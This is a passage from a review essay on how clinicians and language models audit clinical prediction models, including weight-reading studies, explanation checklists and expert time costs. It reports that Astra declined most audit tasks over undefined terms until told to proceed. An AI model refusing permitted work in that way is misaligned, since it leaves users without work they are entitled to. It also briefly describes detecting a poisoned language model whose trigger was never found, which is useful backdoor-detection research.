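A more serious limit is that the prompt named the three kinds of problem to report, though it didn't mention that a flaw had been planted. In experiments with human users, a warning helped people detect a shortcut if they also had a tool that addressed it, and Astra had both. Liu and Yang accept that their study doesn't show what a language model finds when the prompt doesn't name the kind of flaw, which is when it would need to be more useful than a script.

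The study is a preprint from November 2026, and no other group appears to have responded to it or replicated it yet. Earlier work suggests that the long lists are not unique to Astra. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) had language models work out the rules of hidden systems. When the models could only observe data, they typically either made the rule too complicated or missed part of it. Letting them choose their own queries reduced omissions more than it reduced overcomplication.

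### Do auditors need the weights?

Outsiders rarely get a model's weights, so it matters whether an auditor needs them. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that Astra could read a small neural network's weights and tell what the network had been trained to do. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) compared reading a network's weights with querying it. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a known relationship in most of the networks.

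Astra recovered the relationship every time in networks of 353 weights when it had no tools and the weights were printed in the prompt. In networks of 3,457 weights, it recovered one kind of relationship in only one of three attempts. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned, and described the network's behaviour around one typical patient instead. When it could run code, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and did equally well whether the code gave it the weights or only the predictions.

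They also trained a network on simulated data with a fault that could plausibly occur in hospital records. Many deaths among women farmers over 65 went unrecorded, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated the risk for this group, which made up about 4 per cent of patients. With code, Astra identified the group in all six attempts and nearly always got its boundaries exactly right. A simple search program found the group in under a second but put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

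These results suggest that a model can be audited through its predictions alone, at least if it has only a few dozen named inputs. A hospital could do this without the model's weights, provided the developer allowed enough queries and returned exact probabilities. The skin cancer audit, by contrast, needed the weights to generate its altered photographs.

The wording of the request also mattered. When Astra had no tools and only a one-sentence general instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because the request left a term undefined. It stopped declining when given an additional paragraph telling it to choose a sensible definition and proceed.

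Repair does require the weights, and it was the weakest part. In one task Astra had to raise the log-odds for the women farmers by 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged. Instead it raised them by 0.8 for every patient. This keeps the largest error for any one patient as small as possible, but it corrects only half the error for the women farmers and adds an error of 0.8 for the other 96 per cent of patients.

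### Reading the weights of a radiotherapy network

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested weight reading without any tools. The networks, most with 433 weights and biases, screened requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. Four rules in a written protocol determined which requests a physicist had to see, such as those where the dose limit for the jaw could not be met. All others went to automated planning.

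The flaws came from the training data, so they resemble real shortcuts more closely than the flaws in the stroke test do. In some networks' training data, every request that broke the jaw rule also broke another rule. These networks learned to ignore the jaw and sent every request that broke only the jaw rule to automated planning. Test cases with the same pattern as the training data would not have revealed the fault.

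Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and the weights. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks (confidence interval 67 to 97 per cent). It succeeded on all 15 networks in which a rule had been silenced or a dose threshold shifted, but on only one of the three with a hidden trigger, which made the network ignore a missing structure when the tumour volume fell within a narrow range. It then repaired the 16 networks by changing a median of three numbers. Some repairs used weights so large that they failed in the lower-precision arithmetic often used to run networks, and in most of those cases the network sent every request to automated planning.

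The language model was much worse at recognising a sound network. Of five sound networks, it cleared two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third only when told its time was up, and described that verdict as tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth, where its proposed repair would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong, and it never reached a verdict on the fifth. The service's safety filter interrupted several of these audits, so the result may somewhat understate its ability. Nusrat and Nusrat still consider this the most important result for clinical use, because an auditor must be able to say that nothing is wrong before it can clear a model for patients.

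The four networks in their pilot also had a fault that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5 found the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report this fault. The stroke test could not have revealed such an omission, because Liu and Yang scored only the flaws they had planted.

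In this study the medical knowledge came from people, who wrote the protocol. Once the rules are in that form, a program can run test requests and compare the answers. Nusrat and Nusrat did this for all 21 networks in their main test in 0.4 seconds, and the comparison separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

Other preprints from the same month give reasons to doubt that weight reading would work on larger medical models. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed that Astra and Opus 5.5 can name the game a small network plays, but mostly by reading the first layer, which reveals where things are on the board. On three games the team designed, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the game worked. In 10 of 10 attempts, it also picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training,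 but it never found what triggered the bad behaviour.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Opus 5.5 filled gaps with familiar examples. The network it examined classified satellite photographs with 99.57 per cent accuracy, but Opus 5.5 concluded that it had been trained on a well-known image collection that includes animals. It labelled one output "frog", although a feature that favoured that output responded most to trees. The radiotherapy audits show a similar tendency, since all four false claims in that study were that the jaw rule, the most conspicuous rule in the protocol, was at fault. An auditor with this tendency is a poor substitute for a clinician, whose job is partly to notice when the familiar explanation doesn't fit.

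### What remains for the clinician

Liu and Yang suggest that a language model should propose problems and a program should check each one before a person reads it. Without that check, the clinician would save little time. The team in Münster spent about three minutes on each curve. At that rate, the 17 problems listed for a typical clean stroke model would take nearly an hour to review, and the 58 unexpected relationships almost three hours. The check would remove three in five of the reported problems. But it would also remove problems that are true only for some patients, and a doctor might care about those patients.

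Someone then has to rank the remaining faults by clinical importance, which differs from size. Two of the flawed tree models predicted death or dependency. In one, the reversed effect of unconsciousness changed the predictions for only 1 per cent of patients, but it cut their predicted odds to about a fiftieth. In the other, the step at age 69 raised the predicted odds about 2.7 times for 63 per cent of patients. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to watch closely would want the first fault fixed at once, but a manager who used it to plan rehabilitation beds might worry more about the second. Ranking the faults therefore also requires knowing what the model is for and what happens to a patient when its prediction is wrong.

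Deciding whether a surprising pattern reflects an error or real knowledge is even harder. Data from later patients can show that a pattern is not noise, but the asthma pattern would have passed that test too, as long as care stayed the same. An abrupt step is not always a fault either, since a real change in treatment can produce one, as dialysis may have done in the creatinine curve. GPT-4 could not choose between its two explanations for the creatinine dip without comparing the curve with treatment records.

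A language model can suggest that comparison, and might carry it out if given access to the records. It is less likely to know things that nobody has published. The doctors in Münster could explain the dip in their clotting curves because they knew how their own hospital had run the test, which an auditor could not have learned from a medical textbook. Clinicians did not judge the language model's written reports in either the stroke test or the radiotherapy study, so it is still unknown whether a doctor who received one would pick out the serious fault.

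## What clinicians need from an explanation in order to audit

Clinicians can find a fault in a model only if the material they see contains a sign of it that they can recognise. The cases below differ in what material clinicians saw, how the findings were checked, and whether the model changed.

| Case | Who judged | What they saw | What they found | Check on the finding | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
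| Collapsed lungs on X-rays | A radiologist | Films the model got wrong | Worse results for patients without a chest drain | She labelled every case for drains and compared the scores | None reported |
| Deaths from pneumonia | The project's doctors | A readable rule | Asthma lowered the predicted risk | The doctors' account of usual care, with no treatment data on asthma | The team withheld its neural network; others later set the asthma term of a readable model to zero |
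| Return to intensive care | Two senior physicians and the developer | 85 curves and heatmaps | Problems in 33 of them | Histograms supported the explanation of the clotting curves; most others had no outside check | The team removed 18 |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | Researchers, two of them training as doctors | Saliency maps and converted films | Reliance on markers and shoulder position | They swapped these features between films | Retraining on cropped films did not help; cleaner data did |
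| Skin cancer | Two dermatologists | 960 pairs of altered photographs | Medical signs, but also hair, tint and background texture | The team shifted the colour of 20,260 images, which tested only the tint | None reported |
| Pneumonia model with a planted age bias | 226 clinicians | Predictions with heatmaps | Nothing recorded; their diagnoses got worse | The researchers had planted the flaw | Not part of the trial |
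| Plasters in skin images | Someone whose profession the study doesn't give | Clusters of images | Reliance on plasters | Researchers pasted plasters onto other images | Retraining brought small gains |
| Discharge after spine surgery | Researchers with a prepared word list | Words ranked by SHAP value | Reliance on discharge words | No test on notes without the words | Retraining with the words masked |
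| Stroke models with planted flaws | GPT-6 Astra | Predictions for invented patients | The flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and many false alarms | A program tested most of the reports | None |

The clinicians who found faults all worked with the researchers. The only outside clinicians in the table are the 226 in the pneumonia trial, and nobody had asked them to look for a fault. None of these studies gave clinicians different explanations of the same faulty model and counted how often they found the fault. The requirements below are therefore inferences from individual successes and failures.

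### Terms a doctor can check

A doctor auditing a model needs explanations in medical terms, not pixels or variable codes. DeGrave and colleagues point out that explaining even one prediction of a skin cancer classifier takes both technical knowledge of AI and expertise in dermatology. Their procedure divided the work so that the dermatologists only named the differences between photographs, without having to understand the network.

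The measurements shown to the doctors in Münster had names from the start, but some of the names were little help. One input was "blood volume out", extrapolated over seven days. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that blood loss may have been useful to the model partly because it indicates a past operation. A doctor who thought the curve reflected only bleeding could misjudge it. An auditor therefore needs to know how the hospital produces a number and what else it might indicate.

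Medical vocabulary also mostly describes disease, so it can lack terms for the shortcuts a model uses. No standard list of the signs of melanoma includes a pink tint over the whole photograph. The dermatologists could report the tint because they began by describing the differences in their own words. In the experiment with a hospital tag on children's hand X-rays, a test limited to six medically relevant areas could not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones. The terms used in an explanation therefore have to cover cameras, treatments and record-keeping as well as disease.

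### The whole model, shown accurately

An explanation of one patient's prediction can be correct and still hide a fault in the model. The most important curve left in the Münster model relates risk to the number of days since the patient last had a breathing tube. The risk is much higher for patients who had the tube immediately before discharge, lower for those who last had it between 0.4 and 4.1 days earlier, and higher again for those with no tube on record. For a patient with no tube on record, an individual explanation would show only that this raised the risk. The full curve also shows that the model adds more risk for this patient than for someone whose tube came out two days before discharge, which a doctor might want to question.

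A network that processes images has no such curves, so the auditor has to look at many examples instead, as DeGrave's team did with the COVID-19 networks.

The explanation must also match what the model computes. An additive model's curves are the model, so a doctor who objects to a curve is objecting to something that affects the predictions. Saliency maps did not reliably match the model in the hand X-ray experiment, where they tended to highlight the hospital's tag even for sound models.

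### Testing, length and records

The best evidence in the table that a model relied on a particular feature came from audits in which someone changed the input. To do this, clinicians need an explanation that leads to a claim specific enough to test. For example, an auditor can test the claim "The model relies on the letter in the corner" by moving the letter to another film. "The model relies on the upper left chest" is too vague, because that area can contain both a collapsed lung and a drain. Where nobody can change the input, an auditor can instead check a claim about past events, such as the Münster team's claim that the hospital had changed its clotting test.

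An explanation also has to be short enough for someone to review in full. At the pace of the Münster review, the original model's 1,423 curves would have taken about 67 hours, and the last curve would probably have received less attention than the first.

Finally, auditors need a way to record what looks wrong. The Münster team noted the problems with every component, so an outsider can see which components it kept despite their problems. The dermatologists used a shared list of features, which let their team count the differences they noted. The clinicians in the pneumonia trial gave only diagnoses, so the results don't show whether any of them noticed that the heatmaps highlighted bones.

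### What radiologists and dermatologists ask for

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 26 radiologists and 20 trainees what would make a model explainable to them, as part of a 30-question survey reported in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. The most popular answer was a model that focuses on relevant features, chosen by 86 per cent of the senior radiologists and 70 per cent of the trainees. Heatmaps were close behind, at 79 and 65 per cent. Among the seniors, 86 per cent also wanted standard scoring systems, such as the one for grading mammograms, but no trainee chose that option. The percentages for the seniors come from only about 14 people, so two or three different answers would have changed them considerably.

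These answers support the demand for medical terms. The participants also valued a feedback mechanism, which is one way to record what looks wrong. To test fidelity, Ketabi and colleagues recommend changing a feature that an explanation highlights and measuring the effect on the model's performance. An auditor would do better to measure the effect on each prediction, because average performance might barely change if some scores rise and others fall.

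Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists about using AI to diagnose melanoma. Many realised that a full account of one prediction might be impossible. They wanted scientific proof that the system was valid, and information about who had designed it, how it worked in general and how it learned. One wanted to know whether the final diagnoses went back into the system as training data. Auditors have a similar need to see the whole model.

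None of the 17 had used AI with patients, so they described what they expected to need. Eleven worked at the clinic where the interviewer was operational director, which may have affected how freely they spoke, although Göndöcs and Dörfler think it made them more honest.

### Studying the users first

Developers seldom study what clinicians need before they build an explanation. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, reviewed 68 papers on models for medical images that were meant to be transparent. None reported studying users' needs beforehand, and only three tested the result with its intended users. Clinicians and engineers wrote 33 of the papers together, so having a clinician on the team did not ensure that it studied users' needs first.

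Chen and colleagues argue that transparency is a relationship between a model and a particular user, not a property of the model. Their INTRPRT guideline therefore begins with the clinical task and the people who will use the explanation. Developers then justify their choice of explanation and state how much evidence they have that it suits those people:

- Level 0: they have not studied the users.
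- Level 1: they have asked the users once, for example in a survey.
- Level 2: they rely on published evidence, such as clinical guidelines.
- Level 3: they have revised the explanation repeatedly with the users' feedback.

A developer who relied only on the radiologists' survey would be at level 1. Chen and colleagues warn that designers at this level may ask irrelevant questions and have no chance to find out. The Münster review could have been a first step towards level 3 if the developers had then built a second version from inputs the doctors chose.

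Of the guideline's later steps, an auditor benefits most from the one in which developers test whether the explanation is correct and, separately, whether it helps its users. Both tests are needed because doctors can like an incorrect heatmap or find a correct one meaningless.

The guideline helps less with shortcuts if developers study only how doctors treat patients. Level 2 evidence often consists of rules for recognising disease, and an explanation built around those rules may leave out a hospital's marker. Developers would also have to study auditors, who are users with their own needs.

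### Which CLIX-M items concern auditing

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist for people who develop, report or review explanations of clinical models. The items come from a qualitative study and earlier research. Item 1 is the purpose of the explanation. Items 2 to 4 are clinical, and doctors rate on four-point scales whether an explanation is relevant and coherent with medical knowledge, and whether they could act on it. Items 5 to 9 cover technical qualities such as correctness and consistency, and items 10 to 14 cover what the explanations reveal about the model.

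Three of the items are directly relevant to auditing. Under item 11, authors report how they used explanations to look for bias. Very high importance for age, race or length of stay could be a warning sign, though age legitimately predicts many illnesses.

Item 12, on troubleshooting, is the most practical. Authors divide the predictions into four groups: correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct all-clears. For each group, they calculate how often each main input appears among the top contributors, along with its mean and spread, and then look for differences between the groups. For images, they should at least compare the groups by eye. The radiologist who found the chest drain did something similar when she noticed that the missed cases had no drain. Brankovic and colleagues caution that the main contributors to right and wrong predictions may overlap.

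Under item 13 of the checklist, authors interpret their findings in light of any audit of the model. In the checklist's example, explanations agree with the known truth only 40 per cent of the time, although an expert considers the main contributors relevant. Reporting both facts lets readers see the poor agreement despite the expert's approval.

Item 5, correctness, needs careful interpretation in an audit. One suggested measure for images is how much the highlighted area overlaps the medically relevant area. If a model relies on a letter in the corner of the image, an accurate map will highlight the letter and score badly. A low score may therefore mean that either the explanation or the model is wrong, and only a test of fidelity can distinguish the two.

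Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to seek wider agreement through an expert panel. They also write that the clinical items may not matter if the only aim is troubleshooting. I agree that an explanation doesn't have to score well on these items to be useful to an auditor. But the ratings can still provide leads, since an input that doctors call irrelevant and the model uses heavily is worth investigating.

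### When a satisfying explanation hides a fault

Advice on what to show clinicians can make auditing harder. Brankovic and colleagues recommend that a dashboard display only highly relevant inputs that doctors can act on. They would omit length of stay, for example, or make it optional, because it predicts deterioration but doctors can't act on it. That is sensible for doctors with little time, but if the model relies too heavily on length of stay, the doctors who see its predictions every day may have no way to notice.

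A similar problem affects the explanations that radiologists prefer. Counterfactual explanations were the least popular option in the survey, chosen by 33 per cent, although counterfactual images revealed the most about the skin cancer classifiers. The participants were probably thinking of their daily work, where an altered scan of a patient would be strange, so their preferences are a poor guide to what an auditor should use.

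Doctors may also miss shortcuts because they consult explanations at the wrong times. Sixteen trainees and ten senior radiologists said they would analyse a model's explanation if the model contradicted them. But a model that recognises collapsed lungs by their drains will usually agree with the radiologist when there is a drain, so no disagreement would prompt the radiologist to check the explanation. One of the interviewed dermatologists expected to rely more on a system the longer it made good predictions, but a shortcut can produce good predictions for years.

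Another dermatologist would remove a lesion that the AI classified as melanoma even if they considered it harmless. This is the safe choice for the patient, and the laboratory result would reveal a false alarm. But if both the doctor and the AI classified a melanoma as a harmless mole, it would not be removed, and nobody would learn of the error until later.

The participants did not treat explanations as a dependable way to find bias. Among the senior radiologists, 86 per cent named bias in the data or training as a major concern, but only half thought an explainable model would reveal it better, and the other half were unsure. Of the 46 participants, 42 called explainability necessary for trust, but most also said a model as good as a radiologist could enter their workflow without it. Large majorities wanted models tested at several hospitals and on future patients.

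Explanations that satisfy clinicians can still help them treat patients. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9 per cent with an AI system's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless lesions they judged correctly. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 did worse. The comparison did not test whether they could find a fault in the system.

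### Trying to prove an explanation wrong

An auditor can test a plausible explanation by treating it as a hypothesis and looking for counterexamples. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for models that analyze tissue images. It treats a heatmap as a measurement and defines an explanation as a description in ordinary language that predicts what the model will do.

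They illustrate this with a classifier that learned to tell cows from camels using photographs of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. "It distinguishes meadows from deserts" is a good explanation because anyone can test it on a photograph of a cow in a desert. Replacing "meadow" with "airplane" would make the explanation fail, so its details matter. Its value also doesn't depend on whether a famous pathologist or a student proposed it.

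Schirris and colleagues tested an existing model that uses microscope slides to estimate risk in patients with bowel cancer. The model scores squares of tissue about a quarter of a millimetre across and combines the scores. Schirris and colleagues wrote an explanation of the model based on its developers' analyses. According to that explanation, disorganised tumour tissue and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

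They then built a slide viewer that displays the model's score for any square the user selects. The user finds a place where one kind of tissue gives way to another and moves the square across the border in small steps. If the explanation is right, the score should change in the predicted direction:

| Tissue that enters the square | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy glands | Lower | Higher |
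| Immune cells | Lower | Higher |
| Fat cells among tumour cells | Higher | Higher, from 6 to 11 in log-odds |

Two of the three claims failed, but the result for fat was highly consistent. Glands often received very high scores elsewhere too, which could matter on a slide with little tumour. Immune cells lowered the score in many other places, so that claim was incomplete rather than simply false.

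This approach meets several of an auditor's demands, because the claims are in a pathologist's terms and the user can test them without writing code. But moving a square to take in glands on one side also removes tissue on the other, so it isolates the effect of one feature less well than swapping a marker between two X-rays. The users also chose the places themselves and did not count how often each claim held. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all tissue, but it doesn't show how much the error matters for patients.

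### Brevity against fidelity

To score a whole explanation, Schirris and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, along with GPT-4o's own description of a square. GPT-4o then had to predict whether the risk model had scored the square high or low. They did this for 132 squares from 15 slides, and separately for the 29 with the most extreme scores. The AUCs were as follows:

| Explanation | All 132 squares | 29 most extreme |
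|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score and cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise the score and tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense about camels scored close to chance and the reversed explanation scored below chance, so GPT-4o was following the explanations it received. But one short sentence scored as well as the detailed explanation. The test recorded each square only as high or low, so it missed changes such as a rise from 6 to 11 when fat appears, because both values count as high. The detailed explanation scored well even though the sliding squares had contradicted two of its claims, so a good overall score does not show that each part of an explanation is true. Schirris and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may also have misread some of the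 squares.

A clinician can remember the sentence about tumour cells but cannot use it to predict the model's output well. Astra's formulas for the stroke models, by contrast, imitated those models closely but were too long to take in.

The developers in Münster avoided this trade-off by making the model itself smaller instead of summarizing it, which reduced its performance somewhat. The 80 curves they kept described the smaller model exactly. Developers can't simply delete most of the inputs to an image network, so an auditor has to accept a summary and test the parts that matter most.

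Other demands on an explanation also conflict. Error bars and histograms make it longer, and Brankovic and colleagues warn that details of uncertainty can overload a clinician under time pressure. But the Münster team needed error bars and histograms to see which bumps in a curve rested on only a few patients. Medical terms can also reduce fidelity. If a program has to describe every prediction in the categories of a mammogram score, it may describe a scanner artefact as the sign of cancer it most resembles. An auditor should therefore be able to see the original image or measurement as well as the term.

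### The cost in expert hours

Few of the studies report how long their experts worked. The four-hour review in Münster involved three people, so it took 12 hours of work, eight of them by senior physicians. That total excludes the preparation, when a senior physician helped the developers sort 1,362 variables from the hospital's database, many of which they merged or discarded.

Annotating the skin cancer images would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours, or nearly ten hours of expert time for each of the five classifiers, excluding the time to check the images for defects and agree on the list of features. Auditing an image network therefore took about as much expert time as auditing the readable model. The image audit produced a list of suspected features, whereas the doctors in Münster could immediately remove a curve from their model.

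Clinicians have to repeat the audit whenever developers retrain a model, because the new version may have learned different things. The version of the Münster model trained on patients in Boston had 66 new curves, which would have taken the same team about three more hours to read at the original pace.
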